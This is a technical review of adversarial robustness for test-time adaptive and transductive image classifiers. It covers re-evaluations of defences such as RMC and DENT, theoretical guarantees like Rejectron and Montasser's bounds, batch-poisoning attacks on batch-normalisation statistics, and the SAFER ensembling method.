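A simple way to attack an adaptive defence is to fool the current model, let the defence adapt to the result, fool the new model, and so on. In the payoff table, this can cycle. Attack B beats Model 1, the defence switches to Model 2, attack A beats Model 2, and the defence switches back. Chen and colleagues' greedy model space attack instead searches for perturbations that fool all the models seen so far, which in the table means looking for attack C.

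Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) used these attacks to re-evaluate several defences in a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The third column gives accuracy against perturbations that AutoAttack computed for a static network, and the last gives the lowest accuracy under any attack they tried.

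| Defence | Static network | Transferred AutoAttack | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, network of Carmon and colleagues | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Retraining after each batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC (runtime masking and cleansing) keeps a store of attacked training images. For each test image, it finds the most similar images in the store and fine-tunes the network on them. With an ordinary network, RMC was more accurate under the transferred attack than on clean images, where its accuracy was 93.1%, which is a warning sign. The stored perturbations were probably so similar to those in the test images that they helped reveal the correct labels. With an adversarially trained network, RMC was less robust than the static network it started from.

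DENT adjusts only the scale and shift of the network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. It starts again from the original weights for each batch. Its designers reported gains of more than 20 points over adversarial training. Chen and colleagues tested it on seven adversarially trained networks and found that robust accuracy changed by between −0.6 and 2.4 points. They used 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The small gains are also uncertain because the attacks on DENT may have been weaker than the AutoAttack evaluation of the static networks. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine adaptive defences and found no significant gain over static models.

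These tests assumed that images reach the defence in their natural order. An attacker who can collect many images and then choose which ones to batch together has an additional advantage, and in that setting Chen and colleagues broke DENT completely.

#### The gain from retraining

The last defence in the table adversarially trains a new network from scratch, with fresh random choices, after the attacker has moved. Chen and colleagues attacked ten networks trained in the same way and tested the perturbations on an eleventh. Its accuracy was 54.1%, about 9 points above the static network's. They found this surprising, but it resembles the coin toss in the payoff example. As they describe it, the retraining does not learn from the test images. The attacker does not know the new network's weights, so the evaluation is a transfer attack. Mądry and colleagues' static network gained even more when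 the attacker did not know its weights.

Keeping the weights secret is a legitimate defence if the system trains a new network for each batch and never reveals it. But each batch then requires a full run of adversarial training, and an attacker who obtained the weights could presumably reduce accuracy to that of an ordinary adversarially trained network.

The first paper by Chen and colleagues has a defence that does learn from the batch. It combines adversarial training with an extra loss that brings the features of attacked training images and test images closer together. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.1% to 53.5%. The method also trains a new network with private randomness, so some of the gain must come from secrecy. Retraining alone gave a similar result, 54.1%, although the experiments are not directly comparable. Comparing both methods on the same architecture would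 better isolate what the test images contribute.

### Guarantees with refusals

Theorists have proved that a batch can help when the family of classifiers has limited flexibility. They measure this flexibility by the VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in the family can label in every possible way. For example, straight-line classifiers in the plane have a VC dimension of 3.

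*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) sets no perturbation budget, so the attacker can replace test inputs with anything. The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled inputs. The attacker, who knows h and the learner's algorithm, then changes any number of the n test inputs. The learner sees the resulting batch and may refuse to label some of the inputs. Refusals are necessary because an attacker who finds one input that h gets wrong could fill the batch with copies of it.

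Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for another classifier in the family that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It refuses to label any input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains. If the family contains the true classifier, that classifier also agrees with h on the training inputs. So once the search ends, h can differ from the true classifier on only a small share of the remaining test inputs. Rejectron also never refuses a training input, so it should rarely refuse a new input from the same distribution.

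With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron mislabels at most a share r of the attacked test inputs, and would refuse at most a share r of the original ones, where

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta .$$

With a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 training inputs, 100,000 test inputs and δ = 0.01, r is about 5.9%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better than order √(d/n) in general, so halving the bound takes roughly four times as much data. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and refusals total less than order √η, which is much larger than η when η is small.

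The theorem limits refusals only on inputs that the attacker leaves unchanged. If the attacker changes the whole batch, Rejectron may refuse all of it, so the theorem gives no lower bound on robust accuracy. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) develops a related method that minimises the worst-case loss, but leaves open how to handle inputs that arrive one at a time.

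The guarantee does not carry over well to deep networks. Chen and colleagues tested an unsupervised version of Rejectron on photographs of traffic signs. It worked against PGD perturbations, but a different attack produced images that Rejectron accepted and the network misclassified. Rejectron also rejected all the images that the researchers had altered harmlessly, such as by making them slightly brighter.

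### Guarantees without refusals

Montasser and colleagues returned to attackers with a limited budget γ and required an answer for every input. Their learner searches the family for a classifier that gives the correct label everywhere within γ of each training input and a constant label everywhere within γ of each attacked test input. The original test input is within γ of the attacked version, so both must receive the same label. The attack therefore cannot change the answer, and the remaining problem is ordinary generalisation to clean inputs.

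With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers is at most

$$\frac{d\log_2 2n+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which is about 0.18% in the numerical example above. Earlier methods for static models needed a number of samples exponential in d. The guarantee also holds if the attacker perturbs the training inputs.

In exchange, the theorem requires a classifier in the family with zero robust error at a budget of 2γ. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, that means perfect robustness at 16/255. If no such classifier exists, the bound becomes twice the lowest robust error at 2γ, plus a term of order √(d/n). If the lowest error at 16/255 were 20%, the bound at 8/255 would be at least 40%, an error that many static networks already match or beat. A large network can also fit arbitrary labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000, which pushes the bound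 above 100%.

Even so, the proof identifies an advantage of a batch. An attacker can tailor each perturbation to a static model, but with a batch, the attacker must commit to all the perturbations before the learner uses them together to rule out classifiers. A static learner cannot imitate this by treating some training inputs as a batch, because it does not have the perturbed versions the attacker would have chosen. As a practical counterpart, Montasser and colleagues suggest training a network to be correct around the training images and stable around the attacked test images. Stability alone would not be enough, because a deep network could be stable around an image and still misclassify it.

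### Malicious inputs that affect other inputs

Unlike a static model, a model that adapts to a whole batch can change the label it gives one person's image because of another person's image. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this to cause errors on images that nobody has altered.

They attacked six adaptation methods, including Tent, on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When 5% of a batch was malicious, the attacker made the model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen clean image in over 92% of attempts on ImageNet. Other versions of the attack raised the error rate across all the clean images, or changed one label while leaving the rest of the batch mostly unaffected. The attacker knew the model's weights before adaptation and could see the other images in the batch, but usually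 didn't need to know which adaptation method the defender used.

The attack works on different methods because most of them recompute the statistics for batch normalisation. A normalisation layer subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A static model takes both from training, while these methods compute them from the test batch. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 have a value of 10. The batch mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4. A clean image with a value of 1 is now normalised to 0.21, and one with 0.4 to −0.04, so even the sign can change. Small shifts across many features and layers can together change the predicted label.

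Wu and colleagues propose combining the batch statistics with those from training. With equal weights on the two means and the two variances, the image with a value of 0.4 gets a normalised value of 0.08, so its sign is correct again. The attack also distorts the later layers most, so a second countermeasure adjusts the statistics to account for this. Wu and colleagues found that these measures helped when combined with an adversarially trained network. But the more weight the training statistics receive, the less the model can adapt to a real change in the images, which is the purpose of test-time adaptation.

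Malicious images can also affect predictions in later batches, because online methods keep their updated weights. RMC is one such method. In one test, Chen and colleagues let it adapt to 100 attacked images, then attacked the next image with knowledge of the updated weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.8%, compared with 44.3% for the static network. Some of this drop comes from the attacker's knowledge of the weights rather than from the earlier images. Restoring the original weights after each batch prevents malicious images from affecting later batches, but it also discards what the model has learned about the test distribution. Such tampering is harder in practice, because an attacker often cannot see other users' images.

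### Streams that mix clean and attacked inputs

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) introduces SAFER, which aims to make existing adaptation methods more stable when part of the incoming data is malicious. It can be added to a method such as Tent without changing that method's adaptation loss. SAFER makes several altered views of each image and combines the model's predictions on them, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more reliable. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may fail on some of the views, and those views then get more weight if the reliability estimates are right.

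On PACS and VLCS, two datasets that test how well a classifier handles images from different sources, Tent and another adaptation method kept much more of their accuracy under attack with SAFER than without it. The comparison with a static model is less clear. In some heavily attacked streams, a robustly trained network that never adapted was more stable than the online methods without SAFER. SAFER often, but not always, kept the benefits of adaptation while avoiding much of the collapse seen in those methods. An attacker could also design perturbations that make the wrong views look reliable.
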